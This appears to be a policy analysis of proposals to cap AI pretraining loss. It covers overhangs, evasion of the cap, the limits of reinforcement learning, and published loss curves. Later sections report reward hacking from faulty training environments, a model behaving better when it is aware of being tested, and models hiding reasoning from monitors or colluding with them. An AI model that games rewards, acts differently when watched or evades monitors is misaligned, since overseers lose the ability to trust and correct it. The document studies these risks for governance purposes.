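The example also leaves out the effect of weaker models on research. If the lack of better AI assistants slowed the search for methods by a fifth, companies would save up 2.4 units of methods instead of 3. Their models would end up 0.6 units below the old trend, or about 18 days behind. The effect would be larger under a longer cap, because each generation of models that companies didn't train would have helped develop the next.

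Companies couldn't use the stored progress as soon as the cap ended, because a very large pretraining run takes months and post-training takes more time. But loss falls gradually during a run, so a company could shorten the wait by training a large new model until it almost reached the permitted loss, pausing, and continuing on the day the cap ended. A rule against this would have to limit a run's compute as well as its final loss.

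The example also assumes that the three sources of progress simply add up. Post-training might achieve more on a better base model, in which case the release would be larger than 4.2 units. Companies might also put less effort into methods they cannot use. This seems unlikely under a cap that everyone expects to end in a few months, but quite likely under one with no end date.

### How much a cap could store up

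At OpenAI's pace since February, a six-month cap that held its loss at 0.76 on the company's own scale would delay a fall of about 0.08. When the cap ended, OpenAI's next base model could drop straight to about 0.68, crossing the whole range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. Developers would then have no models from the middle of that range to learn from.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can also indicate how much unused progress would build up. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, several estimates imply that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every six to eight months. Six months of unused methods would therefore be worth 1.7 to 2 times as much training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that companies improve their algorithms'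 efficiency tenfold each year, which would raise that figure to about 3.2.

Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He mainly discusses one complication in such estimates, which is that many algorithms are scale-dependent. They help little or even do harm in small training runs, and help more as runs get larger. His made-up example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

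Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 study that attributes most apparent progress in pretraining efficiency to a handful of scale-dependent algorithms, which help large models more than small ones. If the study is right, methods that companies found in small experiments under a cap could help more than expected in the first large run afterwards. But companies would also find fewer of these methods, because some would do nothing for a small model and would show their value only at a scale the cap might not allow. I expect this difficulty to matter more during a long cap, after companies had tried the ideas they already had.

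If gw's explanation of the steep fall in OpenAI's loss is right, an overhang has already occurred naturally. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which had a similar effect to an imposed cap. The unused progress then took effect quickly, though over months and probably through several successive increases in scale.

OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are more reassuring, since they showed no matching change in trend during that release. A sudden fall in loss may therefore produce a smaller jump in capability than the invented numbers imply, at least at first. However, post-training may take time to make use of a better base model.

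### What builds up under other proposals

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI down creates an overhang. They illustrate this with a figure based on a cap on general capabilities. Pachocki's proposal would create a bit less overhang than the figure shows, because post-training could continue to improve models. In the example above, a cap on general capabilities would store up all 6 units instead of 4.2. An appendix to their analysis models how each proposal would affect capabilities over time.

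Under compute reallocation, companies would keep buying chips and use most of them to serve customers. This would build up an overhang of compute that they could later move back to capabilities R&D. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that raised capabilities work from 20% of its compute back to the former 66% would almost immediately have 3.3 times as much compute for that work, and progress would spike.

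This spike would probably build more slowly than one from unused methods, because a company that gets its chips back still has to run the experiments. Compute caps slow the search for new methods to the extent that the search depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that it does, but Barnett (2025) thinks much of the work on new algorithms would still be possible under a limit of eight H100 chips, or of the total computation used to train GPT-2. If he is right, unused methods would build up under a compute cap along with unused compute.

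The AI Futures Project considered the compute overhang in its August proposals and called unused chips "dry tinder". It worried most about international agreements, because they could last for years or decades, and if one then collapsed, far more chips would be available for a sudden race. For that case, its Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent that would put the chips at risk. The group thinks the overhang matters less for a slowdown within one country, which it expects to last about a year unless other countries join.

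Companies could build up unused progress even under a full pause on training. The August proposals include a version of this pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. The group expected that companies might generate large amounts of training data before the pause began, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Both would speed up progress after the pause ended.

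Deployment lags always leave an overhang of capability, because companies may train better models but have to wait before using them for AI research. A company that broke the rule could start using its better model for research the same day, without training anything. A thief could also steal that model, whereas a perplexity cap would have prevented the company from training it.

A lag limits the overhang because a company under a three-month lag, for example, never holds back more than the last three months of models, however many years the rule lasts. Those three months could still contain a lot of progress if AI research were speeding up. Under a fixed perplexity cap, or a freeze on the models that companies may use for AI research, the overhang keeps growing for as long as the rule stays the same.

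Lifland and Dean report that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute. One argument for his preference is that blocking deployment puts more of the extra time at higher capability levels. The AI Futures Project's August modelling compared setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research with allowing only models at least nine months old to do AI research. Under the age rule, progress was faster at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. The group considers time at the higher levels more valuable because the risk is greater then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

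### Whether an overhang would make a cap backfire

People argued about overhangs long before OpenAI published its losses. In February 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's plans for very capable AI and wrote that developing it sooner would probably make the transition more gradual because less unused compute would have built up. A month later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics replied that such a pause might backfire, since chips and ideas would accumulate and progress would jump when it ended. By November 2026, Altman supported common limits.

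Leicht still thinks a pause would be a "blunder" because AI progress would halt and later resume in a worse position. He sees pacing differently because it means choosing a speed and adjusting it as the risks change. The simple perplexity cap falls between the two. Pretraining stops at a fixed perplexity and later resumes, but post-training continues, so AI progress doesn't stop. Whether pretraining would resume in a worse position depends on what people did with the time and how much their competitors caught up.

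The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. A six-month cap that did not restrict post-training would reduce American companies' lead less than a six-month halt would. But if Chinese companies stole the methods that American companies were not using, they could apply them immediately and might catch up sooner than the group estimated.

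Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a temporary limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. They add that the faster progress may never come, because a limit might stay in place or governments and companies might lift it only gradually.

The first part of this reply is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the simple cap makes a good trade. In the worked example, the cap adds 4.2 months with weaker models and removes 4.2 months with stronger ones, and the value of that trade depends on what people need the time for. A company can improve its computer security, and a government can set up an auditing body, without stronger models. Larsen and colleagues give inadequate security and society's lack of readiness as two of their reasons for slowing down now, so the added months would be useful for those purposes.

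The trade-off looks worse for alignment research. Researchers learn a lot about how models misbehave by studying the most capable ones, and according to the August proposals, time is more valuable late in an intelligence explosion, once AI systems can do much of the safety work. A release that skipped several levels would remove some of that time. In a related trade-off in Gan's model of safety research, a regulator that takes compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but also leaves people exposed to the risks of each level for longer. A sudden release shortens both the exposure and the learning, so it is attractive only if the skipped levels are dangerous and teach researchers little.

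The overhang argument has also become somewhat weaker since 2023. People did nearly all AI research then, so a pause in training would hardly have slowed the search for better methods. AI systems now do some of that research, and a pause would limit how capable they become.

Lifting the cap gradually would reduce the harm considerably. If companies released the 4.2 units evenly over six months, on top of their normal progress, capabilities would grow at 1.7 units a month instead of jumping. That is still much faster than normal, but evaluators would see models at every level. Pachocki's idea of successive limits would suit this approach if the steps were small. But gradual lifting requires companies to keep to the agreement until the end. A company that broke away early would release its share of the overhang all at once, and its competitors would have a strong reason to do the same.

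I find the reply convincing for a short cap, provided unused compute doesn't go into extra experiments. A cap of a few months stores up only a few months of progress, and in the simple example models return to their old trend after the cap ends but don't rise above it. Extra experiments during the cap could push models above the trend, in which case the cap would have brought the most dangerous capabilities forward. Larsen and colleagues would therefore much prefer a version that also restricts the build-up of methods.

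### Limiting pretraining research as well

The AI Futures Project proposes extending the limits on frontier pretraining runs to algorithmic progress in pretraining. It has separately published working rules for doing this. In the worked example, stopping research on pretraining algorithms is enough to cut the release from 4.2 units to 1.2, and it would also leave less for anyone to steal.

Enforcing such a limit would be much harder than checking the loss of a finished model. Nobody can measure ideas directly, so auditors would have to look at the work that produces and tests them. They could start with the compute accounts that Larsen and Dean propose, using them to find experiments that compare pretraining methods. The rule could then ban those experiments or limit them to a small share of the company's compute.

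Doing forbidden work on unmonitored compute, the evasion Lifland warns about, would be an especially serious problem here. A secret frontier training run needs an enormous number of chips, but if Barnett is right, researchers could develop useful algorithms on very few. A company could rent that many from a cloud provider without anyone noticing the cost. Besides counting GPU-hours, auditors would need to interview staff and protect whistleblowers.

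They would also have to decide which research counts as pretraining research. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, can help in both pretraining and post-training. A method for generating synthetic text might produce data for either, and an architecture that makes a model cheaper to run may also make it cheaper to train. A rule covering all such work would restrict much of the post-training research that a perplexity cap is meant to leave alone. If the rule exempted work with another plausible purpose, companies would come up with one to avoid the restriction.

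Auditors could partly avoid these judgements by measuring results. They could ask a company to train a model on a fixed amount of compute with its current methods, then compare the loss with that of a model trained using the methods it had when the cap began. Davidson describes a similar calculation, in which one estimates how much compute the previous year's methods would have needed to match a new model and divides that by the compute the new model used. In his example, the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations and the new model used 3 × 10^25, so the new methods are about three times as efficient.

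A company could hide progress by leaving its best new method out of the test. The test would also have to be fairly large, because an algorithm whose benefit grows with scale might show a 10% gain in a small run and a fourfold gain in a frontier run. But larger tests cost more, and a large enough test would itself produce a model that crossed the cap. A medium-sized run repeated every month or two might catch gradual improvement from ordinary research, which is probably most of what a company would otherwise accumulate.

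Requiring publication is another way to enforce limits on research. The August proposals would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from a share of compute protected for safety research. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. Extending the requirement to pretraining research would remove much of the incentive to do it, but would also give developers outside the agreement any methods that companies still found. The AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public under an international deal, but for a slowdown in the United States alone it focuses the requirement on safety research.

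Even perfect enforcement would leave the overhang from compute. Companies would keep buying chips, so their first training run after the cap could be much larger than their last one before it. Scale-dependent algorithms they already had would then work better. The 1.2 units in the worked example could therefore be too low. To keep the release small, a company would need a limit on the size of its first new runs or a gradual return to full scale.

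## Post-training, and the authors' verdict, 2 December 2026

Even a perfectly enforced limit on pretraining research would not restrict post-training. Larsen and colleagues treat this gap as the most serious of the four difficulties Pachocki named. They make their argument in one sentence and cite no studies. They are unsure to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better base models. But they find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) relatively efficiently, and they think a SAR could most likely build even smarter systems despite the cap. These two claims need separate evidence, because a base model might be good enough to produce an excellent AI researcher and still limit what that researcher could build.

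### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

If Pachocki is right that post-training mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from pretraining, then post-training, including reinforcement learning, can only improve a model up to a limit set by its base model.

Researchers look for such a limit with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a pass@128 of 1 − 0.98^128, or 92%. If reinforcement learning taught a model something new, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts.

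Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found little sign of this. Their trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in two small models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

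Other experiments show trained models going beyond their base models. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage on competition mathematics as the number of attempts grew, but a 32-billion-parameter one stayed ahead of its base throughout. Both could solve a wider range of logic puzzles than their bases, perhaps because pretraining had included few such puzzles. The researchers suggest that a stronger base model may find new ways of reasoning more easily during reinforcement learning. They also warn that pass@k is sensitive to the sampling method.

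The clearest case is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which describes a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model could not solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewards only complete success has nothing to strengthen when every attempt fails, so the researchers trained the model in stages. It then solved every test puzzle. This shows that post-training is not strictly limited to what a model can already reach by repeated guessing, although the puzzles were narrow and a computer could check every answer.

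Larsen and colleagues' argument would hold even if Yue and colleagues were right about most tasks. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the project about once in a million attempts, which makes it useless as a researcher. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 95% per step, the model would complete 36% of projects. A company could then use it for research, even though the training had taught it no new steps.

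### Whether today's base models could produce a SAR

All these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, where the best public evidence is the history of capability scores. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The difference is 57% of the total, close to the 52% that Ivanov estimated for progress at fixed perplexity by a different method. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, since models without reasoning training also go through post-training, and reasoning models use more computing power to answer.

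Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model arrived, so the two do not line up exactly.

OpenAI's early reasoning models give a more direct test. Between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the company's score in Epoch AI's data rose from 142.7 to 147.1, or about 13 points a year. Mowshowitz sees little change in OpenAI's pretraining over a much longer period that includes those months. So OpenAI seems to have kept close to the full frontier pace without much better pretraining, even after the initial jump that came with reasoning. But two models four months apart can't establish a trend, and each score could be off by one or two points.

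Post-training may also be able to get more out of the newest base models. OpenAI spent almost three years doing this with base models at roughly GPT-4's level. At the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.12 between February and late November 2026, nearly twice the drop of the previous three years. Post-training teams have had only months to work with these newer models. If they need as long as they did with GPT-4, a cap imposed now would leave them years of useful work.

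But a SAR would need excellent research taste as well as high benchmark scores. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulations that fit METR's findings, and in these, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically matches that of a median human researcher. A SAR would have to compete with the best researchers. This estimate is weak evidence about how far AI still has to go, because the model that produced it had failed to predict the recent acceleration.

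Reinforcement learning may be a slow way to cover that distance. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, Toby Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pretraining. The main reason is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score at the end of a long attempt. By a crude count, 30,000 tokens of source code contain about 33,000 bits of information for a model with a loss of 0.76, while a pass-or-fail result for an attempt of the same length contains at most one bit.

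The problem is worse for research than for mathematics. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but a training experiment may take days and thousands of chips to produce a result, and a good idea can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Companies can reduce the problem by rewarding partial progress or having other models grade the work. The gains from o1 to o3 also show that a small amount of well-chosen information can improve a model substantially. Still, Ord's estimate is a reason to doubt the phrase "relatively efficiently", and a company might reach a SAR sooner by improving its base model as well.

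Larsen and colleagues therefore have reason to call it plausible that today's base models are good enough, but nobody has shown that they are. Their case against relying on the cap holds even if the claim is only moderately likely to be true. A cap would probably still delay a SAR that post-training alone could reach. One of the group's simple extrapolations puts SAR in July 2027, seven months after the analysis. If progress ran at 52% of the normal pace, Ivanov's figure, from the start of December, the same extrapolation would give January 2028.

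### From a SAR to smarter systems

There is even less evidence about what a SAR could do on a fixed base, since no SAR exists yet. It could design better reinforcement learning, or make models cheaper to run so that they could think for longer. It could also exploit the fact that the cap applies only to pretraining. A company could train a base model to just within the limit, submit it for testing, and then keep training it on huge amounts of text written by other models. This would be much like pretraining, but the company could call it post-training.

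Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman ability without any pretraining in some fields. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. But AI research doesn't have simple rules or a certain winner, as Go does.

Pachocki's view of compression suggests the opposite. If he is right, a SAR held to a fixed perplexity would find many good ideas but could not use the best of them until the cap ended. It would add greatly to the overhang while producing only modest gains in the meantime.

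Larsen and colleagues' "most likely" is thus a judgement about a system that does not exist. They have good reason for it, because a SAR would by definition be better than the best human researchers at finding ways to improve AI, and the cap blocks only one of those ways. They conclude that a lasting slowdown will need more than limits on perplexity. That conclusion also holds under weaker assumptions, since post-training at its present pace would eventually take models past any capability level the cap was meant to prevent.

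### The three difficulties that trouble them less

Larsen and colleagues expect a shared test set to solve the problem of comparing labs, and they are probably right that a third party could assemble one easily. Getting every company to submit its base models for testing would be harder, but any audited limit would require that kind of cooperation.

The AI Futures Project treats the other two difficulties, the lack of a link to specific tests and safeguards and the unknown floor, as problems about when to slow down. Someone who wants companies to stop at a dangerous level has to know which level that is, but someone who wants them to stop immediately can set the limit at the best current model without predicting what a loss of 0.70 would bring.

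This answer works for starting a cap but not for ending one. After the few months are over, somebody has to decide how far companies may go next. That decision depends on what the next drop in loss would bring, so both difficulties return in full. Keeping the cap in place would postpone the decision, but the overhang would grow.

The answer also assumes that the time to slow down is now. Larsen and colleagues argue that it is, because alignment, control and security are inadequate and society isn't ready for recursive self-improvement. Cotra (2026) seems to share at least part of this view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she points out that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI research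 automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

That reading fits METR's central estimate, but at the low end of METR's range, the company would be well short of the threshold. A reader could also accept that AI is speeding up research and still think companies can manage the risk as they go.

For someone who doubts that the danger is close, the two dismissed difficulties become the main objections to the cap. A limit at today's level would give up useful abilities for little gain in safety, and a limit at a lower perplexity would be a guess. They could still support a shared test and regular publication of the scores, which would be a small burden and make it easier to set a limit later. Pachocki's conditional version might also appeal to them more because it links the limit to progress in monitoring, though he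 too would have to choose a first value.

People who think post-training could soon turn today's base models into a SAR have the strongest reason to slow down at once, but they should also expect the least from a perplexity cap. If a SAR requires much better pretraining, the cap is more likely to work, but slowing down is less urgent. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models could soon be enough, which helps explain why they support the cap but would prefer a different measure.

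### The verdict and its conditions

Larsen and colleagues are positive about the proposal even as it stands. They think it would help if frontier companies adopted a standard that limited pretraining performance, provided a reasonable third party adjudicated it. They would favour the standard much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithmic progress. They prefer other pacing proposals, but think perplexity limits could be part of an optimal regime.

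A rule that covers only some sources of progress still slows those sources, so leaving others out does harm only if the rule pushes out something better. The reply on overhangs likewise states what would have to be true for a temporary cap to do net harm. Neither argument shows how large the benefit would be. The belief that people would notice serious gaming and fix the standard is a reasonable judgement rather than an argument.

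The positive verdict also depends on having a third party to adjudicate, so it would not apply if companies adopted the cap without one. Larsen and colleagues do not say who could adjudicate or who would pay for it.

Their ranking of the proposals is better supported, largely because of post-training. Lifland sorts pacing proposals by whether the limit is conditional, which safeguards it requires, which research inputs it restricts, and what someone must verify. The simple perplexity cap is unconditional, requires no safeguards, and restricts large pretraining runs while leaving most other inputs unrestricted. A compute cap also covers reinforcement learning, which needs many chips. A deployment lag would at least keep a company from immediately using a new SAR to develop its successor.

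Larsen and Dean expect their 15% compute cap to delay AI progress by about a year. At Ivanov's rate, a perplexity cap would have to last 25 months to set companies back a year, and they could make up much of that lost progress afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods and neither has been tested in a real slowdown.

Larsen and Lifland helped write the proposals that they rank above this one. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, but they probably know the strengths of their own plans best. Their involvement also makes their support for this plan a little more credible, especially since it could draw attention away from theirs.

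### Whether a weak standard would displace a better one

Larsen and colleagues call this danger "crowding out". Companies might adopt a perplexity cap, announce that they were pacing AI, and resist anything stricter. Legislators might then turn to other matters. The perplexity cap would slow progress somewhat, but it might prevent a compute cap, which would slow progress more.

Leicht describes the agreement on pacing in Washington and San Francisco as fragile, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version of pacing if nobody works out the details in time. They could well choose a perplexity cap, because it is easy to state and a leading company supports it.

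The reply is that the benefit of creating a real pacing standard most likely outweighs the harm, because people could later extend the standard to progress outside pretraining. Pachocki's wording, as Davidmanheim quotes it, allows for this because it mentions other measurements and successive limits. But successive limits mainly let companies go further once they have met a milestone. Covering post-training would be a different kind of change, and companies would have to agree to it separately.

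Verification is a better argument for the reply. A serious perplexity cap would need the verified compute accounts that Lifland recommends, so companies that accepted the cap would already have auditors and compute records. Adding a limit on capabilities R&D would then be much easier than starting from nothing.

Commercial incentives would work against an extension, however. Companies under the cap would come to depend on post-training for their next products, so a proposal to limit it would threaten more of their business a year later than today.

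Arms control and environmental law offer precedents for both outcomes. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The nuclear powers moved their tests there, and a comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with partial cuts to chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and within three years governments tightened it into a plan to phase out the main ones. Manufacturers had substitutes by then. AI companies have no comparable substitute for better models, so the designers of a perplexity cap would do well to include the later limits on post-training, with dates, in the first agreement.

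## Anthropic's loss curve and its answer to OpenAI, 4 December 2026

Kaplan answered OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, two days after the AI Futures Project published its analysis. He called Pachocki's disclosure a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own pretraining losses in return. Kaplan shares OpenAI's aim, which he describes as avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks a limit based on loss has three drawbacks that a complete pacing regime would have to offset.

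### Anthropic's losses

The values below come from 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
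| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | about November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

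Anthropic's far lower losses don't show that its models are better than OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own code, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. If the two companies' losses were comparable, Claude 1 would predict text much better than OpenAI's newest internal model, whose loss is 0.732.

According to oaoage, only the slopes are comparable. But a tokenizer that cuts text into more tokens makes both the loss and its yearly fall smaller, so it is safer to compare percentages, or each company's rate with its own earlier rate. Anthropic's loss has fallen by 28% since Claude 1, and OpenAI's by 26% since GPT-3.5. These falls look similar over the whole period, although nobody knows how close either company's loss is to its floor.

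The curves differ more in when the loss fell. Anthropic's curve bends fairly gently in 2026, though 机器之心 describes it as turning steeply downward. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model, roughly twice as fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold change in OpenAI's rate, even without its internal model. Without its internal models, Anthropic's rate has barely changed since April.

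This contrast fits gw's explanation that OpenAI released two years of delayed pretraining work at once. Anthropic seems to have had no comparable backlog, though its loss also stayed flat for eight months while it released three Sonnet models. Some points on its curve may share a base model. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining. A perplexity cap would stop a company from pretraining an existing base model further, as well as from training a new one.

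It also matters which model sets the baseline for a cap. If companies had agreed in early December not to go below the loss of their best released models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models would already have broken the agreement. OpenAI's internal model, with a loss of 0.732, is also closer than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, to the window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. At its recent pace, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

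Anthropic already uses the November model internally. Commenters in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, disagreed about how surprising its score was. (Seth Lifland is not the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland.) One thought it was on trend. Another, ptd, estimated that the model would score about 180 on Epoch AI's own scale, three points below the level at which AI would automate coding according to the AI Futures Project's model. ptd expected a SAR between August and October 2027. Those dates are within the range of the AI Futures Project's own extrapolations, but ptd's estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps gaining about two points a month.

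### What loss does well

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. For pacing, it has advantages besides outlasting benchmarks. According to 机器之心, Pachocki says that loss may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and that a company can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

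Like Pachocki, Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's capability much better than training compute does, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

### Similar losses, different scores

The first drawback Kaplan lists is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their AECI scores rise by 10.5 points. The gap is larger for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have losses of about 0.904 and o3 has a loss of 0.902, but their scores are 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively.

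Epoch AI says that when it launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If roughly the same is true of AECI points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks about four times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could, and o3 tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o could.

GPT-4.5 is an even more awkward case for a cap. Its loss is 0.876, clearly lower than o3's, but its score is only 137. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, relays the point that a loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. A limit of 0.89, for instance, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3.

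This is strong evidence against using loss to judge finished models, but weaker evidence against using it to judge a base model's potential. OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o3, and Mowshowitz observed that the much later GPT-5.5 has a similar loss. A cap that blocked GPT-4.5 would also have blocked the more capable models OpenAI could eventually have built on a base of that quality.

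Loss and score are more closely linked in the 2026 models, with some exceptions. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly worse. Kaplan's examples and Ivanov's regression on open-weight models both suggest that a company under a cap could keep improving its models, though probably more slowly than without one.

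### A worse loss at no cost

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could game the metric. Larsen and colleagues illustrated this with a model that never writes the letter Z. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are subtler. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule. It could also add a second training objective or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Another option is to switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in steps instead of predicting one token after another.

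Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. This could happen even if the company doesn't intend to cheat, because a cap gives its engineers a reason to choose the method with the higher loss when two work equally well. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice egregious gaming, but these choices would look like ordinary engineering.

Kaplan also points out that a worse loss does a company almost no harm, because neither its customers nor its staff care about the loss itself. To score worse on a general capability index, the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch a lie.

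This argument works best for models that companies sell. A company could train an internal model to be excellent at AI research and mediocre at most other things, and a broad index would understate the ability that recursive self-improvement depends on. It is also impossible to measure a model's capability score before the model exists.

### Whether a cap would favour riskier training

The third drawback Kaplan lists adds the most to the AI Futures Project's analysis. He expects companies under a cap to apply very intensive reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even add ordinary next-token prediction to the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not count it. He thinks this could produce less well-aligned models.

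His reasoning starts with how reinforcement learning goes wrong. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, each with tasks and a reward for success. If the reward in one is faulty, intensive training strengthens whatever behaviour exploits the fault, and the model may learn to seek high scores in general. 凤凰网科技 reports that, according to Anthropic, faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Pretraining, by contrast, has a single, simple objective. Kaplan says that over several generations of Claude, smarter base models have generalised better from alignment training.

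He supports this with the results of an automated audit of four recent models. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The largest model's score is 16% lower than the smallest's. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better. The four models also went through the same kind of post-training, so the comparison shows what happens when the base model gets better, but not what happens when a company applies much more reinforcement learning to the same base, which is the change he fears.

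Pachocki worries about the opposite risk, that better pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's evidence for this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But he replies that monitor models can improve along with the models they watch. In a passage quoted in the Lifland thread, he says that monitors trained separately, through supervised learning, are unlikely to collude with the model they watch.

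A commenter there, 2001zhaozhao, doubted that such monitors would keep up, because they wouldn't benefit from advances in reinforcement learning. If that is right, a perplexity cap would make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning would keep strengthening the models while their monitors, which depend more on pretraining, stopped improving. Kaplan's reply is therefore most convincing when pretraining and reinforcement learning advance together.

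The AI Futures Project published its analysis before Kaplan's post and did not consider this danger. Larsen and colleagues argued that the gap in post-training makes a cap incomplete but not harmful, unless it crowds out something better. That argument assumes that capping pretraining doesn't make the remaining progress more dangerous.

Ivanov's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more dangerous post-training gains would have to be than pretraining gains for a cap to increase risk. The open-weight frontier gains 13.3 points a year, of which 6.9 come at fixed perplexity. Suppose a cap removes the other 6.4, but companies move enough effort to post-training to raise the 6.9 to 9.8. They would lose 6.4 points from better base models and gain 2.9 from extra post-training. If risk grew in proportion to points, the cap would make the year more dangerous only if each extra point from post-training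 added more than 2.2 times as much risk as a point from pretraining.

Nobody has measured that ratio. If better base models make alignment easier, points from pretraining may add little risk, and the ratio could well exceed 2.2. But the calculation leaves out the benefit of slower progress, which would give companies time to repair faulty environments. Kaplan gives a plausible reason why a cap on pretraining alone could do net harm, but his argument is a better reason to limit reinforcement learning as well.

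### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the general capability of finished models, using an index such as ECI. He would have evaluators directly test the models' ability to evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved in it. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

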